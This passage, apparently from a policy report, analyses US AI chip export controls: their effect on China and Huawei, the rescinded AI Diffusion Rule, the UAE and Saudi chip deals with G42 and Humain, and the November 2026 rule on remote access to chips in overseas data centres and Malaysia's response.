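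On this view, better enforcement would achieve more. Without smuggling, China would have had about a third less computing power at the end of 2025. Huawei could not have made nearly as many chips that year without TSMC's processors and foreign memory. Some of the failures were also avoidable, since the restrictions on memory came more than two years after the first restrictions on chips, and the delay gave Chinese companies time to stockpile memory.

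Critics reply that the controls have created a Chinese chip industry that will make the controls useless. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News. Every chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China is a possible sale for Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips and fix the software faults its customers find. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

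Many of the chips Huawei sold in 2025 contained foreign parts, so rising sales are weaker evidence of independence than they appear. China also wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes domestic production as a national priority with many billions of dollars behind it. The controls may have sped up this effort by guaranteeing customers for Chinese chips.

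When the United States relaxed the controls, China restricted imports of the H20 and H200, which weakens arguments on both sides. It undercuts the claim that selling chips keeps China dependent, and suggests that the United States can no longer regain much influence by offering older chips. It also means that the shortage was partly China's own choice, so supporters of the controls cannot credit them with all of it. Critics can answer that China would not have turned the chips away if the United States had never cut off supply, but nobody can test that.

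The best evidence will probably come from Huawei's production in 2027, when its foreign memory should have run out. If output falls or stalls, the controls on memory and machines are working, and China's growth up to 2026 owed a lot to leaks in the controls. If output keeps rising on Chinese parts, the critics' case becomes much stronger. Production figures would need to separate Chinese memory from smuggled memory, because otherwise smuggling would be mistaken for domestic manufacturing.

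Another sign would be a frontier model that a Chinese company trained entirely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek trained V4 partly on Huawei chips, but Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage of training used them. The stage matters because initial training on trillions of words takes far more computing power than the later adjustments.

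Black-market prices would also help show whether Chinese chips can replace US ones. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese chips became good substitutes, that premium should shrink even if enforcement stayed strict.

The critics and supporters may both be right, but about different periods. The controls seem to have denied China a great deal of computing power in the 2020s and given it more reason to do without American suppliers in the 2030s. That trade-off might be worthwhile if the United States used the time to negotiate an agreement, but the controls include no plan for doing so.

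### If the United States stayed outside

The United States might also be the holdout from an AI agreement. Its absence would do more damage than China's, because it has most of the world's AI computing power and the leading developers. But it depends on foreign suppliers too, according to Epoch AI's data on chip components.

| Supplier state | What it could withhold | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
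| Taiwan | processors and advanced packaging | within months |
| South Korea | high-bandwidth memory | within months, though the American company Micron makes some |
| Japan | chipmaking equipment and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers | within months for photoresist, which does not keep for long |
| Netherlands | EUV machines, spare parts and repairs | years for new machines, sooner for repairs |

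*AI Chip Supply Chain*, a guide by the campaign group PauseAI, adds that EUV machines have a remote off switch. If ASML used it, the Netherlands could also affect machines already in American factories.

The loss of new chips would be severe because the supply is growing so fast. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone is on course to ship 23 million in 2026. Missing a year of deliveries could therefore leave American developers with roughly half the computing power they had planned for. But they would keep the chips they already had, which would be more than enough to go on training frontier models, so a cutoff could slow the United States but would not bring it under a cap.

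The supplier states would also have strong reasons not to take part. Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American help against a Chinese attack. Japan and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States and host its troops, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally. For these governments, the danger of losing that protection could easily outweigh the danger from American AI.

Their companies would also lose most of their AI business. China could not replace the lost sales, because its companies buy far fewer advanced chips and US controls already restrict what they may buy. If the suppliers sold to China despite the controls, the United States could punish them further.

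American retaliation could also stop chip production. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix use American machines and design software, and ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. This dependence allows the foreign direct product rule to reach factories in Taiwan, and it would also let the United States shut down much of the supply chain. Everyone would then lose chips, including the members of the agreement.

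The United States is also building alternatives. TSMC makes advanced processors in Arizona, where the American government could try to keep the factory running whatever Taiwan decided. Intel and Micron also have US factories. All these factories need foreign materials and machines and could not replace Asian production soon, but they would make a long embargo less effective.

Smaller measures would be more realistic than an embargo. The supplier states could jointly refuse to expand deliveries until the United States accepted inspections, or offer American companies priority if they complied. Taiwan is the supplier most able to cut off American developers quickly, but it also has the most to fear from doing so because it relies on the United States for protection. Even the smaller measures would require it to risk a quarrel with the United States.

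## Chips in exchange for safeguards: the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf deals

Most countries that want AI chips cannot make them and are unlikely to be able to soon, so the states that control supply can ask for something in return. The United States has tried this in two ways. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out one set of conditions for the whole world. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply and instead negotiated with individual buyers, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

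Both approaches offered chips in exchange for safeguards, which is also the bargain at the center of Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement.

### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule gave 18 allies unrestricted access to advanced chips: ten members of the European Union, plus Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo remained shut out. The remaining countries, more than 100, formed a middle group that could buy only limited quantities. Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

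The limits depended on the buyer. The chip figures below are in Nvidia H100 equivalents and come from Harithas, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any buyer placing small orders | about 1,700 a year without a license |
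| All buyers without special approval in one middle-group country | about 50,000 in total through 2027, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with the United States |
| Approved company from the middle group | 100,000 per country at the end of 2025, rising to 270,000 a year later and to 320,000 at the end of 2027 |
| Approved company from an allied country | up to 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, and less than 7 percent in any one country there |

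American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), so buyers could not get around them by ordering fewer but stronger chips. The exemption for small orders was 26.9 million TPP a year, enough for 1,699 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. As chips improved, the same limit would cover fewer of them. Harithas calculates that a country's allowance of 50,000 H100s would cover about 13,200 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip.

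Approved companies had their own allowances. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company's purchases stopped counting against its country's limit once it was approved. This gave governments a reason to help their largest companies qualify, since it left more chips for the country's other buyers.

BIS wanted to keep the middle group about one generation behind the most advanced AI models. The rule treated a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations. But 50,000 H100s in one place, running at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, could complete a training run of that size in about eleven weeks. The limits would have kept these countries behind an advancing frontier without holding them below a fixed amount of training compute. An AI agreement with a fixed cap on training would need far lower chip limits, or inspectors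 who could see what the chips were doing.

### Conditions for data centers and model weights

To win approval, a company had to meet security requirements. Harithas counts 19, covering tasks such as guarding chips in transit, reporting where they were installed, vetting staff and disposing of old hardware. BIS also required companies to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data.

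Companies from the middle group faced closer scrutiny than those from allied countries. They had to show that they were cutting their dependence on Chinese suppliers, and BIS strongly encouraged them to get an assurance from their own government before they applied. Four American departments then reviewed each application.

The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it on their own chips. Companies needed a license to export a closed model's weights, which its developer does not publish, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. BIS would normally refuse the license, but exports to most users in the allied countries were exempt.

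Published weights were exempt too, since BIS could hardly control something that anyone could download. Harithas warns that this gave developers in the middle group a reason to publish. A company that had trained a powerful model on American-controlled chips could avoid the license requirement by publishing the weights. Such an incentive would work against an agreement meant to contain dangerous models.

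The rule came closest to overseeing AI development by requiring approved companies from allied countries to notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model. According to Harithas, the main concern was that a foreign subsidiary might train a large model and pass the weights to China. The rule did not require companies to test models for dangerous abilities or to stop training if they found any.

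### Why the rule failed

Many governments objected to their rank as well as to the limits. The middle group included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. A European Commission spokesperson said EU countries were "not a security risk" and so should be able to buy American chips without limits, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025).

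Nvidia and AMD argued that the restrictions would push customers toward China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators that the rule had sent 120 countries the message that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put the company over the 7 percent limit.

Harithas did not expect China to replace American chips soon, because Huawei was one or two generations behind and would have to serve Chinese customers first. He worried more that countries in the middle group might gradually start cooperating on less advanced AI systems that were good enough for most purposes and made them less dependent on the United States or China. He argued that being a weak competitor in AI is very different from being told "you are not allowed to try."

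Not everyone objected to the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a license for every advanced chip, so the rule gave them new ways to buy. Harithas thought the UAE was well placed to gain because it had spent months negotiating security terms. Malaysia and India, which had faced no such restrictions, stood to lose the most.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as its main reasons that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster report that BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, only on 19 November 2026.

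The quantity limits never restrained anyone, so nobody knows whether the middle group would have accepted the safeguards, distanced themselves from the United States or turned to China. Some of the same countries face restrictions anyway. BIS singled out five countries for new license requirements in November 2026, and Harithas had named four of them (Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil) among those the Diffusion Rule would hurt.

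### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The UAE began bargaining for chips before the Diffusion Rule existed. Its leading AI company is G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. By early 2024 it had promised to remove the equipment and had sold its Chinese investments.

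In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Smith joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI products on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an assurance agreement on security, which they had developed with both governments but did not publish.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms of Microsoft's deal with G42 comes from Microsoft. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that G42 would have to check who its customers were. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the UAE's courts. This left a private company to enforce promises that mattered mainly to governments, and to do so it would have to bring a case against a business partner in which it had just invested $1.5 billion.

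### The announcements of May 2025

President Trump visited the Gulf in the same week that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. On 15 May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. According to the US Commerce Department, G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate data centers there. The UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. It would also finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

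These official statements did not specify how many chips the UAE would get. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If G42's chips were all GB300s, its share for one year would have the computing power of about 380,000 H100s by Harithas's conversion, which is more than the Diffusion Rule would have let an approved company install in the UAE by the end of 2027.

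Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) dates the company's launch to May 2025. Nvidia said that month that Humain would buy 18,000 GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand chips over five years. AMD announced a separate plan with Humain worth up to $10 billion. The companies still needed American export licenses to carry out either plan.

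### From announcements to chips

The licenses took months. Microsoft said it had received permission in September 2025 to send more chips to its own data centers in the UAE. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300s each to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the details of those requirements.

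By Harithas's conversion, 35,000 GB300s have the computing power of about 133,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved company the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 270,000 a year later. The first licenses therefore allowed about as much computing power as the rule that the administration had called counterproductive, and much less than the reported promise of 500,000 chips a year.

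The UAE's position then improved greatly. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), let three kinds of buyers there receive advanced chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries

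The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Other companies can apply for the same treatment, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. The rule does not explain what that would involve. Moving to the United States would bring the two companies more directly under American law, which would make any conditions easier to enforce. This is a much bigger demand than asking a buyer to certify how it will use the goods. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* adds that the two companies may receive only computing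 goods on these terms, while the government and the American companies can also get other sensitive items.

BIS explained the change partly by calling the UAE a regional leader in export controls. An American export control officer works in the country to help monitor trade. BIS also cited the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Better safeguards were only one of several reasons the UAE got easier access, much as India's growing market and strategic value had helped it win its nuclear exemption.

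Construction has gone ahead despite the war. Nvidia said in October 2026 that its plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes plans for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster within the Abu Dhabi campus, with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In December, G42's data center company finished the two buildings for this first capacity and began preparing them for operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Neither company's statement gives the number of chips that have arrived.

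Saudi Arabia has moved more slowly, and the July rule did not change its status. In August 2026 AMD systems were serving Humain's customers there, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about 27,000 chips. The first are due to be installed by the end of 2026, and newer models in 2027.

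At the same ratio of chips to power, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could hold about 64,000 chips. If they were GB300s, which run typical training work about 2.5 times as fast as H100s, they would have roughly twice the computing capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger. The full campus would be 25 times larger than the first 200 megawatts.

### What the recipients accepted

Only some of these conditions appear in published rules. Others are known from official announcements that leave out the details, or from companies' own accounts of private contracts.

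| Condition | Who accepted it | Best evidence | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or avoid Chinese equipment | G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment; Humain said it would not buy any | company statements and press interviews | keep technology from China |
| Protect chips and report on them | G42 and Humain | US announcement of November 2025, without detailed terms | prevent theft and diversion |
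| Screen customers | G42 | Microsoft's account of its contract | keep out prohibited users |
| Supply license-free chips only to approved users | buyers in the UAE | published rule of July 2026 | prevent diversion |
| Prevent re-export of American technology | UAE government | US announcement of May 2025 | prevent diversion |
| Invest in the United States | both governments | official announcements | bring in money and data centers |
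| Test models or limit their training | nobody, as far as is known | none | safety of the models |

Nearly all the security conditions concern China. They are meant to stop chips from leaving the UAE, Chinese companies from using them remotely, and Chinese equipment from exposing secrets. BIS's general rules on end uses and end users still apply in the UAE, so even a buyer that needs no license cannot, for example, use the chips for a prohibited weapons program. But none of the published terms would stop G42 from training a model of any size or require it to check whether the model was dangerous.

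G42 has made safety promises outside these deals. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other developers in a voluntary commitment to assess severe risks from their most advanced models, and it later published a safety framework. The United States did not make access to chips conditional on either, so G42 could abandon both without losing that access.

The promise to avoid Huawei could still matter for an AI agreement, because if a country has no other source of AI chips, safeguards on the American ones cover almost all of its AI computing power. The conditions would then come close to the full-scope safeguards that nuclear suppliers demand, even though they formally apply only to the goods supplied. Huawei could undo this without selling many chips, because safeguards on American chips reveal little about a country that also runs Chinese ones.

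### A template or a sale

Supporters of the deals can point to how much the UAE conceded. Although it is rich and has close links to China, it removed Chinese equipment, accepted American oversight of who uses its chips and may let its leading AI company become American. It did this to get chips of a quality it could not find elsewhere. If the United States can obtain such terms to keep chips from China, it could in principle also ask for inspections of large training runs.

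David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also argued in May 2025 that large-scale smuggling would be easy to catch because the chips sit in racks weighing about two tons, which an inspector can count at the data center. This is a reasonable answer to fears that the chips will be physically moved elsewhere. But counting racks does not show who is using the chips remotely or what model they are training, so it would verify only part of an AI agreement.

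The other main argument for the deals is that refusing to sell would eventually have led the Gulf states to buy from Huawei. This threat was weak in 2025 because Huawei could not meet demand in China and the Gulf companies wanted the best chips available. The United States therefore had more bargaining power than the argument implies, though that power will shrink if Chinese production grows.

Critics think the United States used its leverage for the wrong things. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained in May 2025 that nobody had explained how the Gulf states would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. The later announcements covered this only in general terms. A government can have good reasons to withhold a data center's security details, since they would help an attacker, but that does not explain why the public cannot see what counts as a breach, who checks for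 one and what the penalty is.

The investment promises do nothing to make the chips safer, but they give the American government a reason to keep sales going. The Trump family's private interests have added to suspicion about the government's motives. In May 2025 a company partly owned by the family disclosed that MGX was using the company's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in a cryptocurrency exchange. The White House denied that such business influenced policy.

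Critics also object to building so much computing power abroad. The Diffusion Rule would have kept most of it in the United States and allied countries. A five-gigawatt campus could become a very large compute haven if the UAE stayed outside a later AI agreement. The danger depends on who controls the chips. If the United States joined the agreement, it could order Microsoft or OpenAI to obey the limits in Abu Dhabi as it could at home. It would have less control over G42, and even less over chips belonging to the UAE's armed forces.

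The Diffusion Rule's terms were public, so companies knew what they had to do to qualify. Its weakness as a template was that it ranked countries by how much the United States trusted them, and a Polish or Indian company could not earn the same access as a French one through better security. Bilateral deals let the supplier adjust the terms to each buyer, but they also give buyers grounds to ask why another got a better offer, as Saudi Arabia now has reason to ask about the UAE. An AI agreement could publish its conditions, as the rule did, and also promise chips on equal terms to any state that met them, which neither American approach did.

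### If a buyer breaks its promise

A chip buyer, unlike a buyer of reactor fuel, does not need regular deliveries to keep operating. If the UAE broke a condition, the United States could stop selling it chips, but those already installed would probably keep working for years. The July rule does not require their return, and the expiry of G42's approval would end only its license-free access to new ones.

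Losing future deliveries would still hurt, because the Gulf's projects depend heavily on Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, warned in November that turmoil at the company could complicate them. The risk of a cutoff gives the UAE a good reason to avoid small or gradual violations, but it would be a weaker deterrent against a single large one. At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, G42's first 35,000 GB300s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks. The run could be over before American officials had discovered it, argued about the evidence and stopped the next shipment.

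The United States could also prosecute companies that break export rules, blacklist them, or block software updates and repairs. Its controls can also apply when the chips' use changes after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule can require a license when a data center begins to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. But no similar rule covers a UAE company that uses its own chips to train a dangerous model.

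American companies that run data centers in Abu Dhabi could cut off a customer immediately, which is faster than any legal penalty. That would work only while they kept physical control of the site. The UAE supplies the electricity, land and police, and in a serious dispute it could take over the buildings. Hardware that a supplier can disable remotely might help, but the published Gulf terms do not require it.

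The UAE's investments could serve as security for its promises, since the United States could freeze some of the $1 trillion if the UAE seized American data centers or passed chips to China. But the United States also depends on the UAE. American companies have expensive equipment there, and the American military relies on the country as a partner against Iran. As the two governments invest more in each other, the UAE would lose more from a breach, but the United States may also become more reluctant to call something a breach.

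The supplier would keep more leverage if it released the chips in stages, as inspectors confirmed compliance. The November 2025 licenses suited this approach because they fixed quantities. The July 2026 rule dropped the quantity limit and kept only an expiry date for G42 and Core42. On 6 April 2027 BIS will have to decide whether to let their approval lapse. If it renews the approval without publicly finding that they kept their promises, other buyers may conclude that such deadlines mean little.

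## Controls on rented computing: the US rule of November 2026

The United States asked the Gulf buyers to control who used their chips, but until November 2026 it had no general rule on renting chips. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could rent them in Malaysia. Its engineers could send their data to a data center there, train a model, and download the finished weights in Beijing, without the chips ever entering China.

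This gap came from the American legal definition of an export, which covered shipping a chip abroad but not letting a foreign customer use it remotely. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules and confirmed this in 2014, according to a note by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

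Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies already needed a license to buy advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had confirmed in its May guidance. But a subsidiary in Singapore could still rent computing power from a Singaporean company that had bought its chips legally.

### What now needs a license

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is an interim rule, so BIS could change it after public comments close in January 2027. BIS issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS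 rule written outside the agency.

BIS controls the chips that make the rental possible, but still does not license the rental itself. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it will go to a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as based there if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, is there. In American export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions. BIS will decide applications case by case.

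Suppose a data center in Spain orders 5,000 chips and plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. The seller needs a license before shipping the order. If the data center serves only Spanish banks at first and takes on the Chinese customer a year later, its owner or operator needs a license at that point. BIS can regulate the contract between these two foreign companies because it treats the new use as a new transfer of the chips.

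American export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so an operator cannot escape the rule by buying the chips inside a foreign-made server.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the chips that run them can also train a language model, so applying the exemption correctly depends on the operator knowing what its customer is running.

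Data centers that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license "or face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier services contestable, and operators can point to BIS's 2009 advice. But an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips would take a large risk by ignoring the deadline while it disputed those claims.

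The 90 days also give existing customers time to finish a training run of 10^26 operations, which takes about eleven weeks on 50,000 H100s.

### A limit of about 760 H100s

The license requirement applies when a data center provides these companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which puts the limit at about 758 H100s. By Harithas's conversion, the newer GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, which lowers the limit to about 200. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three full racks would exceed it.

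The table compares the limit with two large data centers, again assuming that chips achieve 30 percent of their theoretical speed in training.

| Computing power | Size | Time for a training run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's limit, in H100s | 757 chips | about 14 years |
| The rule's limit, in GB300s | 200 chips | about 21 years |
| Huawei's Horinger data center | equal to 81,000 H100s | about 7 weeks |
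| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | equal to about 1.2 million H100s | about 3 days |

Colossus 2 has roughly 1,500 times as much computing power as the rule allows without a license. A Chinese developer could use 757 H100s for experiments or to adjust a finished model, but not to train a frontier model from scratch.

The newer chips take longer in the table because BIS measures a chip's performance by the type of operation on which it scores highest. For the GB300, these are 4-bit operations, which suit running finished models better than training them. In ordinary training, 200 GB300s do about as much work as 500 H100s, so the limit becomes stricter as data centers replace their chips.

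The rule adds together linked data centers to prevent a company from staying under the limit by, for example, renting 700 H100s at each of 20 sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Training one model across 20 sites would require them to exchange data constantly, which would probably make them linked.

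When a company runs a finished model, by contrast, each site can answer its own users without contacting the others. Twenty unconnected operators might therefore provide a Chinese company with 14,000 H100s to serve its customers, without any of them needing a license under this part of the rule. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and how BIS adds sites together as subjects for public comment.

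The rule also appears not to cover data centers inside the United States, since chips that stay there are not exported. Four days before BIS released the rule, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to address both remote access and American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Licenses for five more countries

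A second requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS fears diversion, regardless of who will use them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without one, while a Malaysian competitor that served only local hospitals would have to apply. The United States can supervise Microsoft more easily, which is a reasonable ground for treating it differently, but the exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The exclusion covers only this second requirement, so an American company abroad would still need a license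 to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

President Trump added to the uncertainty the day after the rule took effect, when he told reporters that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", although the rule had just made it easier for American companies than for others to build them there. EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

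### Knowing the real customer

The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Suppose a startup registered in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 chips. The operator has to find out who owns the startup and whether a Chinese company owns that owner. It must also ask whether the startup will use the chips itself or resell access to them, because the rule also covers indirect access.

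Some operators already had to make such checks. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis published in February 2026, describes the government attaching "know-your-customer" requirements to individual deals. The November rule extends these checks to data centers that never negotiated a deal with the United States.

A cloud provider is well placed to check its customers because it bills them and can see how many chips each one uses. But it also earns money from every customer it accepts. Nvidia has warned operators that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, which gives them another reason to be careful (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

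The case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, shows how long it can take to find out where chips have gone. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that its deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. American officials suspect the company of diverting some of the chips to China, which was illegal long before the new rule.

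EconoTimes gives the official timeline:

- 2024: the Commerce Department opened an investigation after it noticed signs of diversion.
- May 2025: it asked Nvidia for records.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore, and the US Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Singapore is still investigating. The Justice Department has not publicly accused Nvidia of wrongdoing, although Democrats in Congress have asked whether the company contacted investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry.

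About two years passed between the first suspicion and the blacklisting, in a case about physical goods that inspectors could look for and count. At $30,000 a chip, even 1 percent of the reported deals would have bought 4,000 chips, several times the new limit. A secret rental could be harder to prove, because the chips would be where they should be and the suspected operator would hold the evidence in its billing and login records.

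### Malaysia's response

Malaysia had a lot to lose from the rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit, or about $30 billion.

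Malaysia's government chose to cooperate. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply. He also wanted the United States to explain the licensing requirements and what they meant for data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Malaysia told its data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services.

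But Malaysian officials did not know who owned the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that on 1 December Johari asked parliament how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He has asked the United States for a list of the importers. The request is sensible, since Nvidia knows its direct buyers and BIS will see the license applications. A haven's government may be willing to enforce a supplier's rules but unable to do so unless the supplier shares what it knows.

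Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that his government would enforce export laws but would not accept terms that stopped China from investing or making chips in Malaysia. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, but China invested around 38 billion.

Singapore was already working with American investigators on the Megaspeed case. Before BIS released the rule, Malaysia had said it was cooperating with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

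### Lost and delayed business

The early estimates of the damage are large, but the evidence for them is weak. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stopped. Teoh's report appeared on 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, so the bankers were reacting to the smuggling investigation and to what they expected the United States to do. The deals may also resume once lenders understand the licensing process.

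Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company, fell by as much as 19 percent during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant in Johor, the center of Malaysia's data center industry, told Mustaffa that investors were still in the market but had become more selective. Projects that depend on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding, while data centers that serve social media and online shops may lose less.

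The most pessimistic forecast came from an anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project, who told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The former manager also said that operators sometimes secure a good price by reserving more electricity than they are sure to need, with half of it meant for Chinese clients. Operators might therefore never have built some of this capacity even without the rule.

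Better evidence should come after 17 February, when operators with large Chinese customers will have had to get a license, end the service or risk continuing without one.

### What would bind a compute haven

Malaysia's data centers provide foreign developers with land, electricity and chips, as a compute haven would, though Malaysia is not defying any AI agreement. The November rule can influence the data centers' owners without Malaysia's consent because they need more chips. An operator that hopes to expand, or to replace its chips every few years, has good reason to obey BIS. The threat of losing future chips is weaker against a single large violation, as with the Gulf buyers, and against an owner that plans to leave the business.

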